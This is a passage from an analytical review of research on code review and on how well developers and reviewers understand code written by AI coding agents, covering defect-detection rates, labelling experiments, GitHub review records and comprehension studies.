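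Like Bacchelli and Bird's count, this split doesn't measure what share of faults reviewers found. In two of the three samples, more than half of the tasks passed review unchanged, and nobody knows how many faults remained in them.

If reviewers have fewer code comments and names to correct because agents write tidy code, the value of human review will depend more on judging the design and finding functional faults, which people often miss.

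### Longer changes and faster reading

None of these researchers gave reviewers the same faults in a short change and a long one, so the evidence about size is indirect. Averaged over the three methods, Basili and Selby's professionals found about 75% of the seven faults in a list-handling program of about 150 lines, but only about 28% of the twelve in the longest program, which maintained a bibliography. The difference may not be due to size alone, because the short program's faults were probably easier to find as well. In four of the seven, the program treated a list as one item shorter than it was, so a reader who spotted one would soon see the others.

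In ConQAT, reviews led to more rework when a change touched more files or altered more text. With the amount of altered text and other factors held constant, each extra file was associated with about 5% more changes during review. But larger changes usually contain more to fix, and Beller and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers also missed a larger share of the problems.

The professionals in Basili and Selby's study estimated that they spent about two and three-quarter hours on each program, a reading speed of roughly 85 lines an hour. At that pace, a change of 1,000 lines would take about twelve hours to review, which is probably more than most teams would allow.

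Yet people who spent longer did not find more faults. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who took longer were more likely to notice the password in the log, but time had no clear link to noticing the outdated scrambling method. Participants in both studies chose their own pace, and a slow reader may be careful or confused. So these results can't show how reviewers would do if they had to read twice as fast because twice as much code was waiting.

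The order of the files might also matter. A reviewer who runs out of time or patience will probably do worst on the files that come last, and in a long diff that could be a lot of code. None of these experiments varied the order, so this is a guess.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than the formula predicts

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) had people review web applications that were open to SQL injection. Braz and colleagues describe the reviewers' effectiveness as relatively low, even though the reviewers were looking for security problems. Edmundson and colleagues warned that finding a vulnerability might take several reviewers, which could make manual review too expensive.

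If one reviewer finds a share *d* of the defects, and a second reviewer working independently finds the same share of those the first missed, together they find 1 − (1 − *d*)². At the 60% rate of the professionals who read code, two such reviewers would find 84% of the defects and three would find about 94%.

These figures are too optimistic, because some defects are harder than others for nearly everyone. Basili and Selby's code readers found about 71% of computation faults, where a calculation gives the wrong value, but only about 21% of data faults, where the program misuses a data structure, for example by never checking whether a table has room for another entry. In a program with equal numbers of each, one reader would find 46% of the faults on average, and the formula predicts 71% for two. But two such readers would find about 92% of the computation faults and 38% of the data faults,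 which is 65% overall. Three would find 74%, against a predicted 84%. The programs contained only three data faults, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the formula overestimates whenever some faults are hard for everybody.

Reviewers may also read a change less carefully if they see that a colleague has already approved it, or if they count on a later check that nobody is planning to do. One participant in the 2022 experiment, who missed the outdated scrambling method, said, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

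Colleagues who have worked together for years may also have the same blind spots. In ConQAT, the reviewer's identity had no significant effect on the amount of rework. The developers attributed this to their long collaboration, and one thought that review had given the team a common understanding of how to write code. That helps consistency, but it may also mean that a second reviewer from the same team looks for much the same things as the first. Similar amounts of rework don't prove this, however.

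Braz and colleagues cite several studies of real projects in which more reviews and more reviewers were associated with more secure software, and one study of Chromium, the open-source browser project, that contradicts those findings.

Two reviewers can find more defects if they are given different jobs. Based on the 2022 figures, it would take about twenty unprompted reviewers, working independently, to match one prompted reviewer's chance of noticing the password in the log. This estimate is shaky because it depends on the one person in 33 who noticed it unprompted. Asking one of two reviewers to concentrate on security takes much less effort than adding that many reviewers. Combining methods may help for the same reason. Basili and Selby's code readers were better at finding wrong assumptions that one part of a program made about another, while functional testers were better at finding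 cases where the program took the wrong branch.

### The same reviewers with more code to check

Even if reviewers stay as good as they were, more defects get past them when there is more code. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a month, with 20 defects among them. If the reviewers find 60% of the defects, 8 escape. If the team starts producing 200 changes a month of the same quality and the reviewers still find 60%, 16 escape. The number that escape is the number of changes, times the average number of defects in each, times the share that reviewers miss (1 − *d*).

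To keep the number of missed defects at 8 after output doubles, the reviewers have to find 80% of the defects. If output grows tenfold, they have to find 96%. Two independent reviewers who each find 60% would be enough for the doubled output, but the team would have four times as much reviewing to do, because there would be twice as many changes and each would be read twice. If the team has no more hours for review than before, *d*, the share of defects found, may well fall.

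How much the total number of defects matters depends on what kind they are. A company that ships twice as many useful features might reasonably accept twice as many small bugs, but twice as many security flaws would be harder to accept because an attacker may need only one.

Agents could also put fewer defects into each change. If they halved the rate, the team could double its output and still let only 8 defects through, as long as reviewers still found 60%. But *d* may differ for AI-written code, because it depends so much on the kind of defect. If models learn to avoid textbook mistakes such as SQL injection, a larger share of the remaining defects will be like the unchecked number, which about four out of five reviewers missed at first.

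## Reviewing agents' changes compared with reviewing people's changes

The share of defects that reviewers find may also depend on how carefully they read an agent's code. A reviewer who distrusts agents may slow down, and one who has seen an agent's last fifty changes pass their tests may skim. It is hard to tell from ordinary reviews which happens, because agents' code also differs from people's code. A reviewer who spends longer on an agent's change may distrust agents, or the change may be harder to follow.

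### The same code with and without a label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated the two explanations by showing people human-written code and claiming that a model had written parts of it. Their 32 participants, mostly software developers, worked for 20 organisations in two European countries and had an average of seven years' experience. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers took the files from versions of two popular open-source projects from before October 2021 so that they could be confident people had written all of the code.

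The researchers chose seven passages of code. The shortest was two lines long, and another was 25. For each passage, some participants saw a highlighted label crediting it to CodeForgeAI, a tool the researchers had invented, and others saw the same lines without the label. Because the code was identical, any difference in how the two groups read a passage must come from the label and what it led people to believe.

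An eye tracker recorded the participants' fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, during which the reader takes in what is there, and a saccade is the jump to the next spot. The total fixation time on a passage shows how long someone spent processing it. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants fixated longer on the labelled passages. On the 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. On a six-line passage with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to the original 15. On very short or simple passages, the label made almost no difference. Saccades stayed the same length, roughly 85 to 110 pixels, with or without the label.

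Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but were no more thorough. That conclusion depends on using the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between points, as the only measure of thoroughness. A person who reads a passage line by line twice makes jumps of the same length as a person who reads it once, yet most people would call the second reading an extra check. The data are equally consistent with reviewers doing more of the same kind of reading on labelled code.

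The experiment does not show whether the extra reading helped, because it did not score how many defects the participants found. The researchers planted faults in all four files only to make the reviews realistic, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Khojah and colleagues cite work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who fixated longer on faulty code tended to find more of the faults, but Braz and colleagues' 2022 results on reviewing time were mixed.

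Reasons other than distrust may also explain some of the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code, while others read it first as documentation. Comparing code with a description takes time whoever wrote the code. The highlighting may also have drawn people's attention. A similar label with a colleague's name and a note on what she was trying to do would have made a better comparison.

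In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code, and 12 said they had looked for different things in the labelled parts. Those who trusted models more tended to check readability and consistency, while those who trusted them less tended to check the logic. One game developer gave strangely complex code the benefit of the doubt if a person wrote it, because "there's probably a reason behind it", but the same oddity in an AI-written function would look like a mistake. That seems a sensible habit, but it would not have helped in the shop, because the engineer's odd semicolons were correct and the agent's error was in quotation marks that looked ordinary.

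Other experiments with labels have had mixed results, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Tang and colleagues found that 28 students put more effort into checking and repairing code, and did it better, when they knew a model had written it. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether they would accept a proposed revision, and found no clear effect of labelling it as human or AI work. More complex revisions made the developers more likely to accept incorrect code. Singh and colleagues' study is probably more relevant here, because reviewers also decide whether to accept changes. It suggests that a label alone may not protect a team from a complicated change that looks right but is wrong.

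### How reviewers say they work

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. About 78% of them had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were mainly AI-written. Each person answered matching questions about changes by people and changes by AI, so the answers show how the same reviewers say they treat the two.

About 65% of respondents initially trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24% trust them equally and 11% trust them more. Respondents also ranked eight review activities from 1 (takes the most time) to 8 (takes the least). The table gives the average ranks.

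| Activity | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the purpose from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
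| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |

Reviewers spend the most time reading the description when a colleague wrote the change, but that activity ranks fourth when an AI wrote it. Running the code, checking its tests and inspecting the code around it all rank higher than they do for a colleague's change. This shift seems reasonable, because an AI's descriptions are fluent whether or not the code works. But considering the design and giving feedback rank lower, and reviewers use these to judge whether a change fits and to pass on what they know. The ranks don't show how long each activity takes, so a reviewer who spends twice as long on AI-written changes could rank design lower and still spend more time on it than for a colleague's change.

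The respondents use tests more on AI-written changes but find them less convincing. When they check difficult logic, 65% say they run or inspect tests for AI-written code, compared with 52% for human-written code. Yet only 24% say that tests covering the risky behaviour are what usually convinces them to approve an AI-written change, compared with 41% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, 55% want to have reasoned through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28% for human-written ones. These answers are consistent because an agent can build the same mistaken assumption into both the code and its test, so a reviewer may learn something from running the test without treating a pass as proof.

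They also say they are stricter when part of a change remains uncertain. For a colleague's change, 19% would typically block approval until the question was settled, and 20% would approve it with a note. For an AI-written change, 44% would block it and 5% would approve it with a note. Fewer would ask for clarification about difficult logic in an AI-written change (50%, compared with 71% for a colleague's), perhaps because they doubt the person who wrote the prompt could answer. For 29%, uncertainty about who owns an AI-written change is a reason to pause the review, twice the share for human-written changes.

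The survey also asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 said they were harder, and 64 of them gave the most common explanation, that the AI lacked knowledge of the project and its constraints. The wording of the question invited complaints, so the 158 is weak evidence that the changes are harder to approve. The explanation is more interesting because it describes the warehouse problem. One respondent wrote that AI "usually only sees a small portion of the system".

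*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) appears to draw on the same 239 people. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it had a clear purpose and a limited scope, and if a person would answer questions about it and maintain the code later. Together, the two papers are still one set of self-reports, and people may act quite differently in a busy week. In the eye-tracking experiment, for example, participants who said they treated all code alike still tended to give the labelled parts some extra attention.

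### Who reviews agents' pull requests on GitHub

GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, holds records of what reviewers actually did. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used AIDev, a dataset that identifies pull requests by coding agents, and limited it to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They found 33,596 agents' pull requests. Of these, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that had one, 7,625 had comments only from AI agents, 1,316 only from people, and 4,034 (31%) from both. (The paper's text prints 40.34% for the last group, which does not match its own count.)

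People left comments on 5,350 of the agents' pull requests, or 16%. Some of these comments were only a word of thanks or a command to an automated tool.

The low figure of 16 per cent looks less alarming when compared with the figure for people's changes in the same projects. The table shows what share of all pull requests had each kind of review. The last two columns cover only projects with pull requests from both agents and people in the data.

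| Recorded review | Agents' changes, all projects | Agents' changes, shared projects | People's changes, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the shared projects, agents' changes had a recorded review slightly more often than people's did, and people commented on about 30% of each. Outside the shared projects, about three-quarters of the agents' changes had no recorded review. The 61% therefore reflects the projects in which agents submitted most of their changes more than it reflects how reviewers treat agents. Some of those projects may rarely review changes from anyone.

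The bigger difference is in what people write. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments with a set of text-matching rules. On people's changes, 94% of the comments were feedback or ordinary workflow remarks, and fewer than 2% were instructions to an AI agent. On agents' changes, 66% were feedback or workflow remarks and 26% were instructions to an agent. (The rest were commands or messages for other automated tools.)

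Some of these instructions involve review, because the rules count any comment that contains an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix". That includes comments in which a reviewer has found a missing check and tells the agent to add it. Even if every instruction counts as feedback, people made about 0.60 feedback comments per agent's pull request and 0.75 per person's. Without the instructions, the figures are 0.43 and 0.74. People joined in about equally often, but wrote somewhat less about agents' changes.

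Many of the recorded reviews, even of human-written changes, involved no people, so the quality of the AI agents' comments matters too. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI reviewers made and 56.5% of those that people made. AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, though, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions. Of 383 sampled AI suggestions that projects did not adopt, 29% were incorrect or would have broken the code.

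### Fewer questions about why

Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation begins with a comment on a block of changed code. They used a language model to sort these first comments into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft, and the model's labels agreed well with one researcher's labels on a sample of 383.

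When people commented on human-written code, 31% of their first comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% when they commented on agents' code. The figures come from 116,874 conversations about people's code and 6,519 about agents' code. They describe different changes, so they don't show a decline over time.

About 43% of the comments on people's code in the study also contained a question, compared with about 23% on agents' code. Comments that made a suggestion without asking anything or criticising the code made up 12% of those on people's code and 33% of those on agents' code. Reviewers seem to discuss changes less with agents than with people, and to give agents more instructions.

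Asking for the reasons behind a change can do more than help the reviewer. In the shop, a colleague's question led the engineer to write down the reason for the semicolons. If reviewers stop asking agents for reasons because they don't expect useful answers, a change may be free of defects and still leave nobody with a better understanding of the system. AI reviewers don't make up for this, since more than 95% of their comments are about defects or code improvement.

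However, reviewers may not have needed to ask some of the missing questions, either because a good description of the change had already answered them or because the reviewers had written the prompt and knew the purpose. The records don't show whether a reviewer already understood the change or didn't try to understand it.

Conversations about agents' code were also 11.8% longer on average, but this is weak evidence of more careful review, because a long conversation can take up a reviewer's time without teaching anyone much about the code. In one of them, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one but later wrote that it could not, and the exchange ran to 16 turns.

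### What the records leave out

Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as no review, because they could not tell whether a person had read the change carefully and found nothing wrong or had not read it at all. The person who set the agent to work may also have read and corrected its code before the pull request appeared. In both cases, the records can make oversight look weaker than it was. They can also make it look stronger, because "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") counts as human feedback even from someone who never opened the file. Duma and colleagues also did not separate merged changes from rejected ones, so the 61% is not the share of agents' code that entered a project without review.

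People may also give agents different work. Suppose reviewers ask for an explanation in 10% of their comments on routine changes and 40% of their comments on design changes, whoever wrote the code. If 30% of the comments on people's code are about routine changes and the rest are about design changes, 31% of all the comments on people's code will ask for an explanation. If 77% of the comments on agents' code are about routine changes, 17% will ask for one. This invented example gives the same 31% and 17% that Zhong and colleagues found, even though its reviewers treat agents and people alike. The real explanation is probably a mixture, but the study did not match the changes by size or difficulty, so nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

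Authorship is also uncertain. Zhong and colleagues identified authors by their accounts, so a change written by a model counts as human-written if a programmer submits it under her own name. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests after finding that automated accounts or AI agents had produced them, but they could catch only those that left a trace. Mistakes like this usually make two groups look more alike than they are. They also mean that the studies come closer to comparing changes submitted from agents' and people's accounts than to comparing AI-written and human-written code. The difference in questions might then depend more on whether a person is there to answer than on who wrote the code.

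The label experiment avoids all three problems because the researchers recorded participants' reading directly, chose the code and knew who had written it. But the participants never saw agents' code, which may have weaknesses that human-written code rarely has.

### Code that already exists elsewhere

One such weakness may be that agents tend to write a new function when the program already has one that does the job. In the shop, for example, an agent might write its own function for formatting addresses without noticing an older one that already allows for the warehouse. The diff would show a new function that seems to work, so the reviewer would have to know about the old one to object.

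Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. Text comparison misses functions that do the same thing in different words, so they used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for functions with similar purposes. They then compared every new function *f* in a pull request with every function *g* already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

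redundancy = max over *f* of ( max over *g* of cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*)) )

Here **v** is a function's vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers first tried to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests, nearly twice the 0.153 for people's.

That doesn't mean agents duplicated twice as much code. A pull request's score is the highest of many comparisons, so one with more new functions has more chances of a high score. The paper also doesn't explain how it scores pull requests that add no functions. If these count as zero and people submit more of them, the human average would be lower even if people reused code no more often than agents. Much of the difference lay between 0.3 and 0.8, and a similarity of 0.4 is not obviously duplication. The result comes from one project. It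 is a reason to suspect that agents reuse less code, and it fits with the verbose code that METR's maintainers complained about, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on the review comments in a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests and found less anger and disgust about agents' changes than about people's. They take this as a sign that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant. But they did not check whether any comment mentioned duplication. The classifier would have rated a polite objection such as "we already have a function for this" as neutral, and people may also be less inclined to get angry at a machine. So the study doesn't show that reviewers missed the duplication.

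### Different kinds of faults

If AI-written code has different faults from human-written code, the habits reviewers formed on their colleagues' code may work less well on it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared about 285,000 Python functions and 222,000 Java functions from public projects with versions that three models wrote from the same short descriptions. The models were gpt-3.5-turbo (as of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which are all old and far weaker than the models behind current coding agents.

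Automatic checkers then looked for known patterns of bad code. Whether human or AI code did worse depended on the model and the programming language. In Python, the checkers raised at least one warning for 55% of the human-written functions, 39% of gpt-3.5-turbo's, and more than 60% of Qwen's and of DeepSeek's. In Java, Qwen's functions had the fewest warnings and DeepSeek's had by far the most, with people's and gpt-3.5-turbo's in between.

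The kinds of warning differed more consistently. People's Java code tended to have complicated branching and overly broad error handling. In Python, nearly half the warnings about human-written code concerned one convention, which discourages using another class's internal parts. The models' code was simpler, but it often included functions that accepted an input and never used it, or leftover statements that print debugging messages. Many of these are weaknesses of style rather than defects, but an unused input can be a symptom of a more serious problem. For example, a function that accepts a customer's country and then ignores it may look tidy but calculate the wrong tax.

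The checkers also looked for security vulnerabilities, and all three models did worse than people in both languages. In Java, the checkers flagged 3% of the human-written functions, 6% of Qwen's, 8% of gpt-3.5-turbo's and 20% of DeepSeek's. In Python, the range was narrower, from just under 6% for people to 8% for the worst models. The code from these older models, at least, more often had serious and well-known problems, such as passwords written directly into the program. Some of these flaws would have been easier for reviewers to catch, since Braz and colleagues' participants found the textbook flaw far more often than the unchecked number.

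This profile may apply only partly to today's agents. The models in this study wrote each function from a description and could not read the rest of the project, run the code or correct it. A coding agent can do all three, and can run the same kind of checker before submitting a change. Cotroneo and colleagues also tested isolated functions, so they could not detect faults in how a change fits the surrounding system.

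The review comments that Zhong and colleagues collected are more recent, but they record only the faults that people noticed. Logic errors accounted for 9% of the comments about defects in agents' code and 16% of those about defects in people's code. Agents may make fewer such errors, or reviewers may miss more of them. To find out which, researchers would have to give reviewers agents' code with known defects and count how many the reviewers find, as Basili and Selby did with human-written programs.

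## An experiment on whether developers understand code they had a model write

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig report an experiment in which they planted known faults in code and counted how many the participants found. The participants had produced most of the code themselves minutes earlier, partly by hand and partly with a model's help, so the experiment mainly tests the developer who prompts a model. It also included code the participants had never seen, which gives some idea of how a colleague might do when first seeing the change in a pull request.

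### Three short tasks and a surprise test

The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each of the three tasks called for a single method, a named block of code that does one job. The first method removed the line break from the end of a piece of text, the second turned a percentage into a grade, and the third calculated an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order.

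Each participant wrote one method alone, produced another by chatting with a model, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They revealed the condition only after participants had read the task description, so that nobody would read more carefully because they expected to write the code by hand.

The researchers used Qwen3-32B, which is small enough for them to run themselves, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning to get faster answers. When they tried it on the grading task beforehand, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants often had to correct its code or prompt it again, because every method had to pass the researchers' tests before the experiment continued.

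Participants believed the study was about code quality, efficiency and how people work with models. The researchers then showed them all three methods with mutations added, which are small deliberate changes that leave the code able to run but make it behave wrongly. Participants had to mark the mutations by reading alone. Each method they had produced contained four mutations and the unseen one contained five, so that nobody could rely on a fixed number.

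Some mutations shifted a number by one, and others reversed a condition or swapped a plus for a minus. This invented example is based on the first task:

```java
static String dropLineBreak(String text) {
    if (text.endsWith("\n")) {
        return text.substring(0, text.length() - 2);  // was: - 1
    }
    return text;
}
```

The `\n` stands for a line break, which counts as one character. The original line removes only that character, but the mutated line removes two, so "cat" followed by a line break becomes "ca". The error is easy to overlook because some systems mark a line break with two characters, and the 2 would be right on those systems. The reader has to know which case the line is meant to handle.

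### How many mutations they found

| | Self-written | Written with the model | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per mutation, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were about 20% faster with code they had written themselves than with generated code, and they found about 11% more mutations. In absolute terms, the second gap is 8.5 percentage points, or roughly one extra mutation for every three people.

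Oertel and colleagues tested a combined measure for statistical significance, the number of seconds a participant needed per mutation found, rather than testing each of these differences separately. They adjusted it for the task, the order and the participant's skills. On this measure, people were about 22% faster with self-written code than with generated code. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.043), and the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 38%.

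The gap between generated and unseen code is much larger and much more certain. Participants needed 52% less time per mutation in code they had produced with the model than in code they had never seen (p < 0.001). Finding a mutation took about 2.7 times as long in unseen code as in self-written code. (The paper's text states this comparison backwards.) So prompting a model, reading its answer and getting the code to work seem to teach a developer quite a lot about a short method. A colleague seeing the same code for the first time is much slower at spotting small mistakes in it.

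Participants took about 14 and a half minutes to produce a method with the model and nearly 25 minutes without it. The later search took 30 seconds longer when they had used the model, so a developer would have to return to the method about twenty times before the slower searches used up the ten minutes saved. This estimate leaves out the faults the developer misses, which could do much more harm than a delay of a few seconds.

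Screen recordings showed about the same amount of checking in both conditions, although people might be expected to check code more carefully if they understand it less. For example, 25 participants ran the test suite on their own code and 27 ran it on generated code. In interviews, ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

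The researchers used the share of final lines that came from the model as a sign of reliance, and the amount of the task description that participants copied into their prompts as a sign of low engagement. Participants who scored higher on either measure found mutations more slowly, and those who scored high on both were slower than the two effects added together would predict. Those who rated themselves as more proficient with models were also slower. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it can't show that copying causes poor understanding. Someone who found the task hard or boring might both copy more and search less well.

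### Remembering code and understanding it

Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the mutations they found in self-written code, but for only 34% of those they found in generated code. Combined with the detection rates, this means that they found roughly 52 of every 100 mutations in self-written code from memory and 36 by working them out. For generated code, the figures are about 27 and 53. So the advantage of self-written code appears to come from memory. (This doesn't mean that people reason better about generated code, since they might have worked out many of the remembered mutations anyway.)

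The code was correct when the participant last saw it, so anyone who remembers the line can tell that it has changed. Memory often doesn't help in this way in code review, because a model's own mistakes are in the code from the start. To test the skill a reviewer needs, researchers would have to leave those mistakes in the code.

The experiment also doesn't show how long the advantage lasts, because only minutes passed between writing and searching. After six months, the gap could shrink if developers have forgotten the lines of both methods. It could also grow if people who write code themselves remember their reasons for longer than they remember the lines.

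Still, mutation-finding also seems to measure some understanding. Before the search, participants rated how well they understood each solution from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per mutation. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests people have some idea of what they don't understand. But 18 of the 33 people with usable ratings gave both their methods the same score.

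The experiment's main limitation is its small tasks. Someone can find a wrong number in a ten-line method without knowing anything about a warehouse program, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether developers can judge how a change fits a system. The small model also makes the result harder to apply to current tools, and it is unclear whether developers would understand a stronger model's code better or worse. They would have less to correct, so they might learn less about the code, but it might also be closer to what they expected and therefore easier to follow.

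### An agent that edits the files itself

Participants in that experiment had to ask for code in a chat and put it into the program themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that also inserts the code itself. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe, played on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn.

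The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so students who used it wrote most of the game themselves. Afterwards, students answered twelve questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from short excerpts in some questions. A model tailored the questions to each student's code, and the researchers checked samples for mistakes.

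| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing gives 50% on the second type of question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. That may not matter much, since a developer can always open the file. The gap on questions about the code's purpose is more worrying, because the students had the code in front of them and often couldn't say what it was for. The groups did equally well on the last type of question, however. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. If the second explanation is right, the agent users kept part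 of the understanding a reviewer most needs.

Agent users also had more code to remember. Their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably because they had finished more of the game. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each student had finished, but code length could still explain some of it.

Next, every student had 20 minutes to extend the game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. A possible explanation, based on the researchers' statistical model, is that two effects cancelled out. Agent users started with more complete code, which raised their scores on the extension task by an estimated 18 percentage points or so, but they understood it less, which lowered their scores by about 20. These estimates rest on correlations between students'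 scores, so they are less reliable than the comparison between the groups. But they fit the common experience that good code is easier to extend, even for someone who doesn't know it well.

### Learning a library and changing an existing program

A developer can also fail to learn things she would have used on the next program. In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers a task using Trio, a Python library that helps a program handle several jobs at once. The library was new to all of them. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o. The others had only web search and the documentation, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

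In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group (p = 0.01). The assistant also didn't save a significant amount of time. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The trade publication PPC Land adds that developers without the assistant ran into three times as many errors during the task. Dealing with those errors may have taught them to debug. Some of Oertel and colleagues' participants similarly said that their own mistakes while writing had taught them where to look for mutations.

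Much professional programming involves working on existing programs. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines. Each student added one feature without help, then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the program without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59).

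Everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour of work on the same program. They should have known the program better by then, so Copilot may have reduced their understanding even though the score stayed flat. But they may have been getting tired, which could also have lowered their scores. With only 15 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and, according to Oertel and colleagues' summary, found no major difference in comprehension between working with AI and without it. But some participants let the AI steer their work. They did well only while they had its help, and struggled to understand the code or apply what they had learned to a new task. A group average can hide people like this, although a subgroup from a 21-person study is weak evidence.

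The two smallest experiments, with 15 and 21 people, found no overall difference, while those with 35, 52 and 54 people all found some loss. A real loss that is often too small to detect in such small groups would produce this pattern. The size of the loss probably depends on how much of the work the tool does, because the clearest losses in understanding one's own code came from an agent that edited the files directly.

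### When somebody else takes over the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) tested a later stage, in which developers changed code that other people had written with or without AI assistance. It found no measurable penalty for the AI-assisted code.

This result is compatible with a loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues compared what a developer knows about code she wrote with what she knows about code she prompted. The developers in *Echoes of AI* had written neither version, so the main thing that could help or hinder them was the code itself. Apparently the AI-assisted code was about as easy for new developers to work with as code written without AI. The experiment could not detect what the original developers had failed to learn, because they were no longer doing the work.

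The same reasoning applies to a colleague who reviews a pull request. The code is new to her whether its author wrote it or had a model write it, so its readability may matter more to her than its origin. The author's understanding matters when the reviewer asks a question. Many of the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment couldn't say what a piece of their own code was for, and an author in that position can't help much if the reviewer asks why it is there.

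This knowledge also matters when the author keeps working on the program. A company that moves its developers to new projects every few months has less of it to lose than one whose developers maintain the same system for years. Group A's members were useful to group B because they still knew their compiler, and no handover experiment can measure the value of having such people around.

### Habits that went with better understanding

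In all of these experiments, some people understood the code well even with AI help. Qiao and colleagues recorded participants' screens while they used Copilot, and compared the eight who scored higher on comprehension with the seven who scored lower. After writing or inserting code, the higher scorers went back to inspect the program 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower scorers. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time looking at Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher scorers. So reading the responses was not enough by itself to understand the code. The higher scorers moved back and forth between changing the program and checking how the change fit into it.

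In the game experiment, the seven students who at some point accepted an agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on comprehension. The six who at some point typed their next prompt instead, which accepted the edits automatically, averaged 62%. But the first group had also scored higher on a web programming test that everyone took beforehand (71% compared with 60%), so part of the difference was probably there already. The first group still did worse than the average chatbot user, who got about 84%, so for students at least, reviewing an agent's diffs carefully did not fully replace writing the code.

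Prior skill affects the comparison of prompts less, because it was almost the same in both groups. Of the agent users, 25 pasted in requirements from the task and averaged 65%. Nine put requirements into technical terms, for example by naming the page element that should show a message, and averaged 74%. To write such a prompt, a student has to decide roughly how the code should work before the agent starts, which is some of the thinking that writing the code would have required.

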